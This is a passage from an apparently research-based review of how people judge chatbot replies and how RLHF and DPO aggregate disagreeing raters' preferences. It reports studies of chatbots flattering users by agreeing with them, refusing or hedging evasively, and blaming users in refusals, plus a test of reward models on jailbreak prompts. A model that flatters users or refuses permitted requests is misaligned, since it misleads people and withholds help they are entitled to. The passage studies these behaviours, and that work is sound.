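People who agreed with the chatbot may have perceived it differently, or they may have liked it more and rated it higher on everything. Eder and colleagues measured satisfaction separately, and it also rose with agreement. If agreement had only made the conversation more pleasant, it should have affected satisfaction most. Its effect was slightly larger on trust (a standardised coefficient of 0.22) and competence (0.19) than on satisfaction (0.16), but these differences are too small to show which explanation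 is right. The conversations were also live, so people who disagreed with the chatbot may have prompted sharper replies.

The participants' impressions of persuasiveness were unreliable. They rated the chatbots that shared their opinions as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to the ones that didn't.

Giving the chatbot a personality similar to the user's didn't have the same benefit. Introverts and extroverts rated an extroverted chatbot similarly, but introverts rated an introverted one as less warm, competent and trustworthy than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep the conversation going when the chatbot was also reserved.

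In one experiment, raters' political party affected how biased replies seemed more than which way they seemed to lean. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) presents the experiment, in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared the replies head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and judged their political slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Democrats would have seen these replies as neutral if agreement were all that mattered. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats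 saw it in those of seven.

Because the replies were anonymous, the companies' reputations can't explain the results. Participants rated models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning. They might have judged differently if they had seen the company's name.

Democrats noticed a slant in their own direction, while the participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues did not, and the reason is not obvious. Some of the replies may have been to the left of the typical Democrat. The Democrats were also asked directly about slant and saw two replies side by side, which may have helped because omissions are then easier to spot. For example, one model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Someone chatting with a single agreeable model has no second reply to compare.

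When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance, participants found the replies less biased and of higher quality. Hall warns that a reply can seem neutral without being accurate, or the reverse.

### Careful or evasive

A neutral reply that seems balanced on the death penalty can come across differently when the subject is a personal quarrel. Cheng and colleagues left a neutral condition out of their experiments, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval of their own actions. Other readers see neutrality as evasion. Refusals, partial answers and hedges are ambiguous in the same way.

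Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) studied how people react when a chatbot holds something back. They gave 480 Americans eight requests, each with a purpose to imagine. One request, for example, was for classic jokes, either to fill a light-hearted coffee table book or to offend someone. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered related information instead, answered partially or answered in full. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales.

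Participants liked full answers best, whatever the purpose. Among the other replies, partial answers did best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on helpfulness, satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and transparency. The transparency result is odd because the researchers designed the partial answers to be vague and seem cooperative without disclosing that anything was missing. Participants still found them more open than "I can't answer that", which is openly a refusal. Someone who knew what the chatbot had left out might well have called the partial answer evasive.

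The best predictor of the ratings was how closely the reply matched the participant's expectations. The imagined purpose made almost no difference. This doesn't prove that expectations caused the ratings, because participants judged the match after reading the reply, and those annoyed by it may have been quicker to say that it wasn't what they expected.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the replies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These models often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage partial answers, the kind of refusal that people minded least.

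The reason a chatbot gives for refusing may also affect how people take it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests. Refusals either gave no reason or cited the model's limitations, its developer's rules or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models mainly called the request wrong, which puts the blame on the user. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies, using detailed written definitions, and agreed every time on which reason the model had given. People can therefore agree on what reason a refusal gives, but the study didn't measure how users felt about it. The same moral objection might seem principled to one person and insulting to another who had an innocent reason for asking.

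When an AI admits that it doesn't know something, the admission can suggest different characters to different people. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on people who used AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research that sometimes says it doesn't know. One user compared this to how a truthful person behaves. Another said that if AVA were human, it would be "a bit reserved, a person of few words". Users generally welcomed these admissions in high-stakes work, where a guess could do damage, but some also wanted AVA to be warmer.

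Hedges such as "I think" or "it might be" make a model seem less confident, but they have a smaller effect on whether people think it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges were added to a model's incorrect statements. The model's perceived confidence fell by 50 points and its perceived correctness by 17, while the share of these statements that people accepted fell from 59% to 34%. When the model generated its own hedges, some were on correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The results for the model's own hedges weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that people may treat a hedge as a warning even when the model is right. These changes in perception and behaviour are weak evidence of whether people like a model that hedges.

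Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model's hedging. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a scoring guide for AI judges credits hedging as a sign that the speaker recognises the limits of their own view. Rehani and colleagues describe an earlier framework, by Cheng and colleagues, that counts hedging as a sign of sycophancy when it replaces clear guidance. Suppose the model had told the woman who lost her job, "It might be better to wait until tomorrow, but it depends on your parents." This reply could score well under the scoring guide for its openness and poorly under Cheng and colleagues' framework for avoiding her question.

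### Human or AI

The clearest way to test the effect of a belief is to change it while keeping the reply the same. Cheng and colleagues did this with 801 people, who imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system.

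Participants who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of returning for more advice 0.67 points higher. Their moral trust was 1.09 points higher. Replies that took the participant's side scored 0.68 points higher on moral trust than replies that didn't. Beliefs about who wrote the reply therefore affected moral trust at least as much as whether the reply took the participant's side.

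The label changed both how participants saw the adviser and how much they liked the advice. Moral trust is a judgement of what the adviser is like, while the likelihood of returning is closer to whether the participant wants more of the same. Moral trust rose the most, which would be surprising if participants had simply liked human advice more and raised all their ratings equally. However, the label made no significant difference to the advice's influence. Supportive replies made people surer that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends, regardless of who they thought had written the replies.

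Raters who produce preference data usually know they are judging an AI. If that knowledge lowers their opinion of both replies equally, it won't affect which one they choose. It could affect their choice if they found warmth less believable from a machine and so marked down warm replies more than blunt ones. The experiment couldn't test this, because all its replies were in the same neutral, machine-like style.

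## How much disagreement comes from groups, individuals and noise

Raters' backgrounds and prior opinions both affect how they judge a reply. A developer also needs to know how much, because collecting more labels averages out momentary errors but not lasting differences between people. If most disagreement comes from those differences, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the average opinion.

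### The parts of a rating

Statisticians separate these sources by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = average + reply effect + rater effect + rater-by-reply effect + momentary error

The reply effect is how far above or below average people in general rate this reply. The rater effect is how generous or harsh this rater is with all replies. The rater-by-reply effect is this rater's particular reaction to this reply. Part of that reaction is a group share, which the rater has in common with people of the same age, country or politics, and the rest is an individual share. Momentary error is whatever would change if the same person rated the same reply again.

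Suppose raters using a seven-point scale give a warm reply 4.5 on average and a blunt one 3.5. Ana is generous and adds a point to everything, so she gives the warm reply 5.5 and the blunt one 4.5. Ben is harsh and takes a point off everything, so he gives them 3.5 and 2.5. Their scores for each reply are two points apart, but both would choose the warm one. Now suppose Ben also dislikes warmth from a machine, so he takes another point off the warm reply and adds one to the blunt reply. He then gives them 2.5 and 3.5 and chooses the blunt one.

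In symbols, let b be the reply effect, c the rater-by-reply effect and e the momentary error. The gap between one rater's scores for replies A and B is

score(A) − score(B) = (b_A − b_B) + (c_A − c_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The average and the rater effect are the same in both scores, so they cancel, but the rater-by-reply effect remains. The standard Bradley-Terry model estimates only the reply effects and treats the rest as noise.

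*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, includes a worked example in which trained raters judge how appropriate language learners' responses are. Differences between responses account for 62% of the total variance (0.871), and differences in harshness between raters account for 10% (0.145). The remaining 28% (0.391) combines the rater-by-response effect, which is a rater's stable personal reaction to a particular response, with momentary error. The two can't be separated when each rater scores each response only once, so the same raters would need to score the same responses again.

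The tutorial gives a reliability of 0.69 for one rater's scores and 0.87 for the mean of three, using the formula

reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391 / number of raters)

This counts the whole 0.391 as error. Averaging over more raters removes both passing errors and lasting personal reactions, and the reliability figure rises in either case.

### Differences between people

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between raters. Ninety adults each described five moments from the past week, then rated short AI-written messages that might have encouraged them to exercise at those moments. Across 2,345 messages, stable differences between participants accounted for 61% of the variance in ratings of effectiveness, 59% for professionalism and about 55% for appropriateness. The share was 82% for how scared the messages made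 people feel, but 23% for empathy.

Most of this is probably the rater effect. A rater who finds every message professional raises the between-person share, but scoring generously wouldn't change which of two messages they chose. The study is therefore good evidence that scores depend heavily on the rater, but only weak evidence that choices do.

The design may also have inflated the shares. One model wrote all the messages for the same purpose, so they probably varied less than an assistant's replies to ordinary users. Each participant read messages about their own circumstances, so some differences between participants may be differences between messages. More than 70% of participants gave negative emotions such as fear the lowest possible rating whatever they read, so the 82% mainly reflects the minority who reacted.

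The low figure for empathy is the most relevant to a model's character. Hofer and colleagues suggest that perceived empathy may depend more on the wording of each message than on the reader. But the rating scale could also explain the low figure, because participants rated empathy from 0 to 100 and everything else from 1 to 7, and a finer scale gives one person's ratings more room to vary. The study can't show which explanation is right.

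### Differences within one person

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written using personal information about them and one written without it. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

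With so few comparisons, the true overall repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have reversed.

A repeat rate of 68% can occur when only 20% of labels, rather than 32%, go against the rater's usual preference. Suppose that people lean towards one reply in each pair and pick it 80% of the time, with the rest depending on mood or attention. Leaving ties aside, the chance of making the same choice twice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

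Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI replies by 1,500 people, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%, though some of the paired prompts did differ in harm. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a minority of very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

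In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt and the reply were identical each time. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 conflicts, including this one, to raters who had no real preference. They attribute another 14 to preferences that raters construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater scored the neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These are interpretations, since we can't tell from the scores alone what a rater was thinking.

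A defender of current practice could reply that choices are still informative when they change with context. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and a reward model can learn that weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for preferences that raters construct on the spot. They reject it when the rater has no preference, or when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as phrasing. One PluriHarms rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

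More data also won't remove inconsistency that leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because people who score nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, though removing raters for any reason would flip some close votes. PluriHarms does not establish whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. Screening them out in advance looks difficult, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

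Tiredness or distress could push many raters in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the Bradley-Terry formula to a rater whose scores depend on a state s:

P(A chosen over B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward model then trains on the average over all the raters' states in the data. Suppose calm raters have no preference between a warm reply and a measured one, while strained raters score the warm reply one point higher. Calm raters choose the warm reply 50% of the time and strained raters 73%. If half the labels come from strained raters, the warm reply wins 62% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't move that share to 50%. If strain pushed equal numbers of raters towards warmth and towards restraint, the effects would cancel out.

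Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they have not measured any raters' states. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary replies.

### Differences in perception

To choose between replies, a rater has to perceive their traits and decide how much to value them, so a change of mind could involve either step. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested perception separately in *Feedback Forensics*. Two of the researchers read 101 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For each of ten traits, they each decided whether it was relevant to the pair and, if so, which reply showed it more. When both found a trait relevant, they picked the same reply 88% of the time, averaged across the ten traits.

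The evidence behind this average is very uneven. The two researchers agreed 89% of the time on which reply was longer and 92% on which had more structured formatting. They agreed every time on politeness and 67% of the time on confidence. But the published agreement figures imply that both found each of these two traits relevant in at most about three pairs, so the 67% is probably two out of three.

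The two raters often disagreed about whether a trait was relevant. Kappa for relevance was 0.09 for politeness and 0.10 for confidence, barely better than chance. The test therefore gives good evidence that two people can agree about length and layout, but hardly any that they can agree about manner. Because the raters were colleagues on the same project, they may also have shared an understanding of the traits that hired raters would lack.

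Some perceptions stay consistent when the same person is asked again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of AI replies were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Two different people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78% of the time.

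Stable perceptions can also differ between people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 Americans imagined themselves in everyday situations and rated each one on 17 qualities, such as how pleasant it was. Agreement was modest, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after averaging nearly four ratings of each situation. But when each person's situations were randomly split into two halves, individual differences in one half correlated at 0.66 with those in the other, which carelessness wouldn't produce. Because the halves contained different situations, the correlation must reflect general tendencies, such as finding most situations pleasant. Some of these tendencies would cancel out when a rater compares two options.

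### Prolific's attempt to predict choices

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026), an update on the project that Petrova and colleagues described, is the most ambitious attempt to explain people's choices. It covers 51 models, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, and 50,769 comparisons in which someone chose an overall winner.

Prolific tried to predict the winning reply from the conversation, using features such as length, hedging and flattery along with AI judgements of quality. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Adding an AI judge that read both replies changed accuracy by about a point, even when the judge also saw the rater's past reasoning. Sorting raters into hidden types did not improve predictions. Adding features based on an AI model's explanations of past choices made predictions 1.4 points worse.

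The 34% of choices that the predictors got wrong could reflect personal tastes that they missed, or choices that people wouldn't repeat. Prolific says that only a test-retest study could distinguish these, and it has not run one. The 68% repeat rate from ten people in the other study can't distinguish them either, even though it is close to the predictors' 66% accuracy. If people repeat 68% of their choices, a predictor could still get up to 80% of them right, as calculated earlier.

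The same reasoning applies to agreement between different people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and a trained predictor reached 65.7%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound, but a predictor that always gave the more popular answer could exceed it, because two experts can disagree whenever either one departs from that answer.

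Prolific also found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's answers to its five questions, and suggests that the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. However, the two percentages measure different things. Guessing gets 50% of choices right but explains none of the variance. For an evenly balanced choice with equal accuracy on both sides, the share of variance explained is

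(2 × accuracy − 1)²

An accuracy of 66% therefore corresponds to about 10% of the variance in choices.

Information about the rater did little to predict which model won, but it helped predict how the rater would decide. Prolific sorted votes by how the answers to the other four questions matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the answers favoured the overall winner. In 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, the rater chose a model that had lost on at least one quality, such as trust. Raters who once showed a pattern more specific than these three were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different models and topics.

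This is good evidence of a stable difference between people, but not necessarily of a difference in judgement. Someone who rushed through the questions and clicked the same model five times would produce the same pattern.

Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. Using a rater's own history improved predictions of whether they would do so from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern among five people who judged 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had already excluded a sixth person, who agreed less with the others, so agreement among all six was somewhat lower.

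According to Prolific, a model's share of wins varies by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles, far more than between demographic groups. Some of this variation arises because Prolific works out the style from the same answers that record the winner. For example, a model that people find trustworthy will rarely win the votes in which the winner lost on trust. Prolific acknowledges that the style describes a judgement already made and can't predict it.

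### The 1% claim

In Prolific's detailed results, demographics explain about 1% of the variation in how much people write in their optional comments. Its headline finding applies that figure to how people judge in general. Two other results are better evidence for this broader claim. The association between demographics and judging style is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the questionnaire works almost identically in every group. Neither result covers which model people choose. Adding rater profiles barely improved Prolific's predictions of choices, which suggests that demographics explain little of those choices too, but Prolific doesn't give a percentage.

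Prolific has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI developers preference data labelled by its participants. Its sales page, *For gaps that automation can't fix*, offers judges of "taste" selected for their discernment, so a finding that demographics miss what matters could help sell that service. But the page also advertises more than 300 filters for choosing participants, so the opposite finding might have been useful too.

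*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) also found no significant evidence that location or language affected participants' preference for AI responses revised to reduce risks, which they chose over the originals 67% of the time. This result doesn't rule out an effect, and a group difference might be larger where opinion is more evenly divided.

### The individual share

Personality might explain some of what demographics do not, and Prolific plans to test this with psychological questionnaires. In *Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 32 people, eight from each of the four types in Keirsey's personality scheme, worked with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on tasks such as data analysis and creative writing. The two models received similar ratings overall, but the type called Rationals strongly preferred GPT-4, while Idealists favoured Claude 3.5. With such small groups,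 a few unusual participants could have produced the pattern.

A more practical test is whether people prefer a model trained on their own ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated AI replies. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: one adapted to their own earlier ratings, one trained on everyone's ratings, and two without this training. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the one adapted to them did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings.

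This suggests that the individual share of the disagreement was small, or at least that this method could use little of it. PRISM has about 45 ratings per person on average, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes, and those tastes may have changed in two years. The pooled model could also adapt to people indirectly, because their questions partly reveal what they want.

### How small differences change the winner

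Even if demographics predict little about any one rater's preferences, demographic groups can prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings varied with raters' age, and Prolific reports that some models' ranks differ by three to four places between the United States and Britain.

Suppose 1,000 younger raters and 1,000 older raters compare models A and B. The younger raters prefer A by 540 votes to 460, and the older raters prefer B by the same margin. Someone who knew only a rater's age group could guess that rater's choice correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Age group therefore explains (2 × 0.54 − 1)² = 0.0064, or 0.64%, of the variance in choices, even though the two groups pick different winners.

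Group size determines whether a developer can detect such a difference. With 1,000 raters in each group, a gap of eight percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 in each, the same gap would be impossible to distinguish from sampling variation. A ranking can make the difference look more important than it is, since 54% corresponds to a lead of only 0.16 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If the developer pools the two groups of 1,000, each model has 1,000 votes, and the totals don't show the disagreement.

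## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Suppose a large number of raters compare a warm reply with a blunt one. Of these raters, 60% like warmth and choose the warm reply with probability 0.9. The other 40% dislike it and choose the warm reply with probability 0.2. If the developer pools their choices, the warm reply's share of wins is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Training then moves the two replies' scores apart until the Bradley-Terry formula gives 62%. The score gap that does this is

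ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

where ln is the natural logarithm. If every rater mildly preferred warmth and chose the warm reply 62% of the time, the gap would be exactly the same. But nobody in the example has a mild preference. The same calculation for each group alone gives a gap of 2.20 in favour of warmth for the majority and 1.39 in favour of bluntness for the minority.

Asking each rater twice would reveal the difference, even though single labels from thousands of new raters wouldn't. The table compares three populations under the assumption that a rater's two answers depend only on their taste and chance.

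| Population | Warm reply wins | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses warmth 62% of the time | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| 60% choose it 90% of the time, 40% choose it 20% of the time | 62% | 53% | 76% |
| 62% always choose it, 38% never do | 62% | 53% | 100% |

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. With three raters per pair, the warm reply wins the vote 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.74.

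### When pooling favours the less valued reply

In this example, warmth would also win if the developer averaged the raters' own score gaps (0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.76). But pooling and averaging can pick different winners. Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A over reply B with probability 0.85, and 40% choose A with probability 0.02. Then

A's share of wins = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.518

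average score gap = 0.6 × ln(0.85 / 0.15) + 0.4 × ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −0.52

A reward model trained on the pooled choices scores A slightly higher than B, by 0.07, even though the average gap favours B. The minority dislikes A much more than the majority likes it, but each vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels.

To say that raters value B more on average, we have to assume that their utilities (how much each rater values a reply) can be compared between people, with one point worth as much to a minority rater as to a majority rater. If a minority rater's point were worth less than two-thirds of a majority rater's, A would have the higher average.

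The calculation also uses how consistently people choose as a measure of how strongly they feel. That can mislead, since someone might pick the reply without a typo 98% of the time and hardly care. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the choice rates. If the minority chose A 10% of the time rather than 2%, the average gap would favour A by 0.16.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, mood and instructions.

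They proved that, with enough data and random pairing, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, after a voting rule of the same name. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies:

Borda count of A = average over replies B of P(A chosen over B)

With only two replies, this ranks them by their share of wins. With more, each rater in effect gives a reply credit for the share of alternatives they like less. A reply earns the same credit whether the rater loves it or only slightly prefers it to the rest, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

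Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives lower scores to replies that mention it. Poorer students then miss information they may need to afford college, so that the majority can avoid a small annoyance.

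When raters are pooled, Borda count and average utility still give the same ranking if the raters' departures from the average are independent between replies and have the same distribution for every reply, as random error might. Differences over character may not meet this condition, because an effusive reply probably divides people more than a plain one does. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings can differ even when most raters prefer the reply with the higher average utility in every pair.

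The researchers proved that any method that computes scores from anonymous comparisons alone will rank some population's average utilities wrongly, even with unlimited data. They don't conclude that developers should always maximise average utility, since a system that gives great weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants warm replies to win could mark down a popular neutral reply that they don't mind.

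Their experiment shows the effect of hidden context in real reward models. Raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, and the less harmful reply in others. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of comparisons and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training.

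| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost some helpfulness and still favoured a quarter of the harmful replies. These raters had followed different instructions, but raters with different tastes would also produce conflicting labels, and the reward model can't identify the cause of the conflict.

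### How bad the result can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

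They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is the person's utility and β measures how reliably choices follow it. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

RLHF's distortion is higher than this, but at most the square of it if the model can produce any reply. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

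| β | Chance of choosing the better reply when the difference is as large as possible | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more reliably, because a person who always picks the reply they prefer makes the same choice whether they prefer it a little or a lot. Some randomness in people's choices helps, because they make fewer mistakes when they care more.

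The proof relies on a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible replies. A fifth of people get a utility of 1 from reply A and 0 from every other reply. The other four fifths get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other reply. When A is compared with another reply, the minority chooses A 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other replies also win half of theirs, so the pooled data doesn't distinguish A from them, even though A's average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

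RLHF can do much worse when the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters. Suppose most comparisons involve a reply C that the penalty prevents the model from producing. The scores of two other replies, A and B, then depend mainly on how often raters prefer each to C. A small minority that loves B can give it the higher score, even if A has a far higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Comparing replies from the model in training should reduce this mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open by how much.

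They also show that an alternative, Nash learning, always has the lowest distortion in the table. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. This improves the worst case but doesn't solve the underlying problem. In the earlier example, where A wins 51.8% of comparisons with B, Nash learning would also choose A if any mixture of the two were permitted.

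Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to give a rough indication of how much developers typically lose, rather than how much they could lose in the worst case. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons and measured the results with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that its best single mixture of coffees would have given it 28% more utility than the one it received. When the method could give different groups different mixtures, the figure fell to 1.08. People's tastes in chatbots may be more or less divided than their tastes in coffee.

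### What DPO can recover

DPO has no separate reward model, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it too ranks replies by Borda count. It can therefore favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In their example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths. The first four rows of the table give the paper's numbers, and the last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

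| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins narrowly, although it has the lowest average utility. If the replies were blunt, measured and effusive instead of short, medium and long, DPO would favour a measured manner that no type of rater strongly prefers.

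A developer might reasonably defend that outcome on the grounds that the medium summary leaves nobody with zero. Comparisons can't support this defence, because they don't show how well off anyone is with either reply. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's utilities gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the choices.

DPO's ranking also depends on which replies the developer happens to compare. In another of their examples, two equally common types rate three replies:

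| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When reply 3 makes up 2% of the replies in the dataset, DPO favours reply 2. When it makes up 4%, DPO favours reply 1, because reply 1 beats reply 3 more often than reply 2 does. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

How much of the average utility DPO can recover depends on what the developer records about raters. With anonymous labels, it can't reliably recover even the ranking. If the developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much raters differ and add a correction:

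P(A chosen over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ''(m) × V

m is the average score gap, V is the variance of that gap between raters, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends. In the earlier example where A wins 51.8% of the time, m is −0.52 and V is about 7.6. The average gap alone would imply that A wins 37% of the time, and the correction raises that prediction to 60%. This is too high, because the approximation works best when raters differ only slightly, but it does show that A can win most comparisons with a lower average score.

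If the developer instead has a label from every type of user on every pair, DPO can learn the best single policy, but only with a training objective that discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no objective that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the discarded pairs and still learn that policy. To use them, a developer has to train separate reward models for different raters, which takes more resources.

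### What raters disagree about

These results assume that disagreement reflects real differences in what people value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Diverging Preferences* by examining pairs of replies on which raters had split. They used the individual labels from MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, raters split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

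The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6). The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
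| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
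| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

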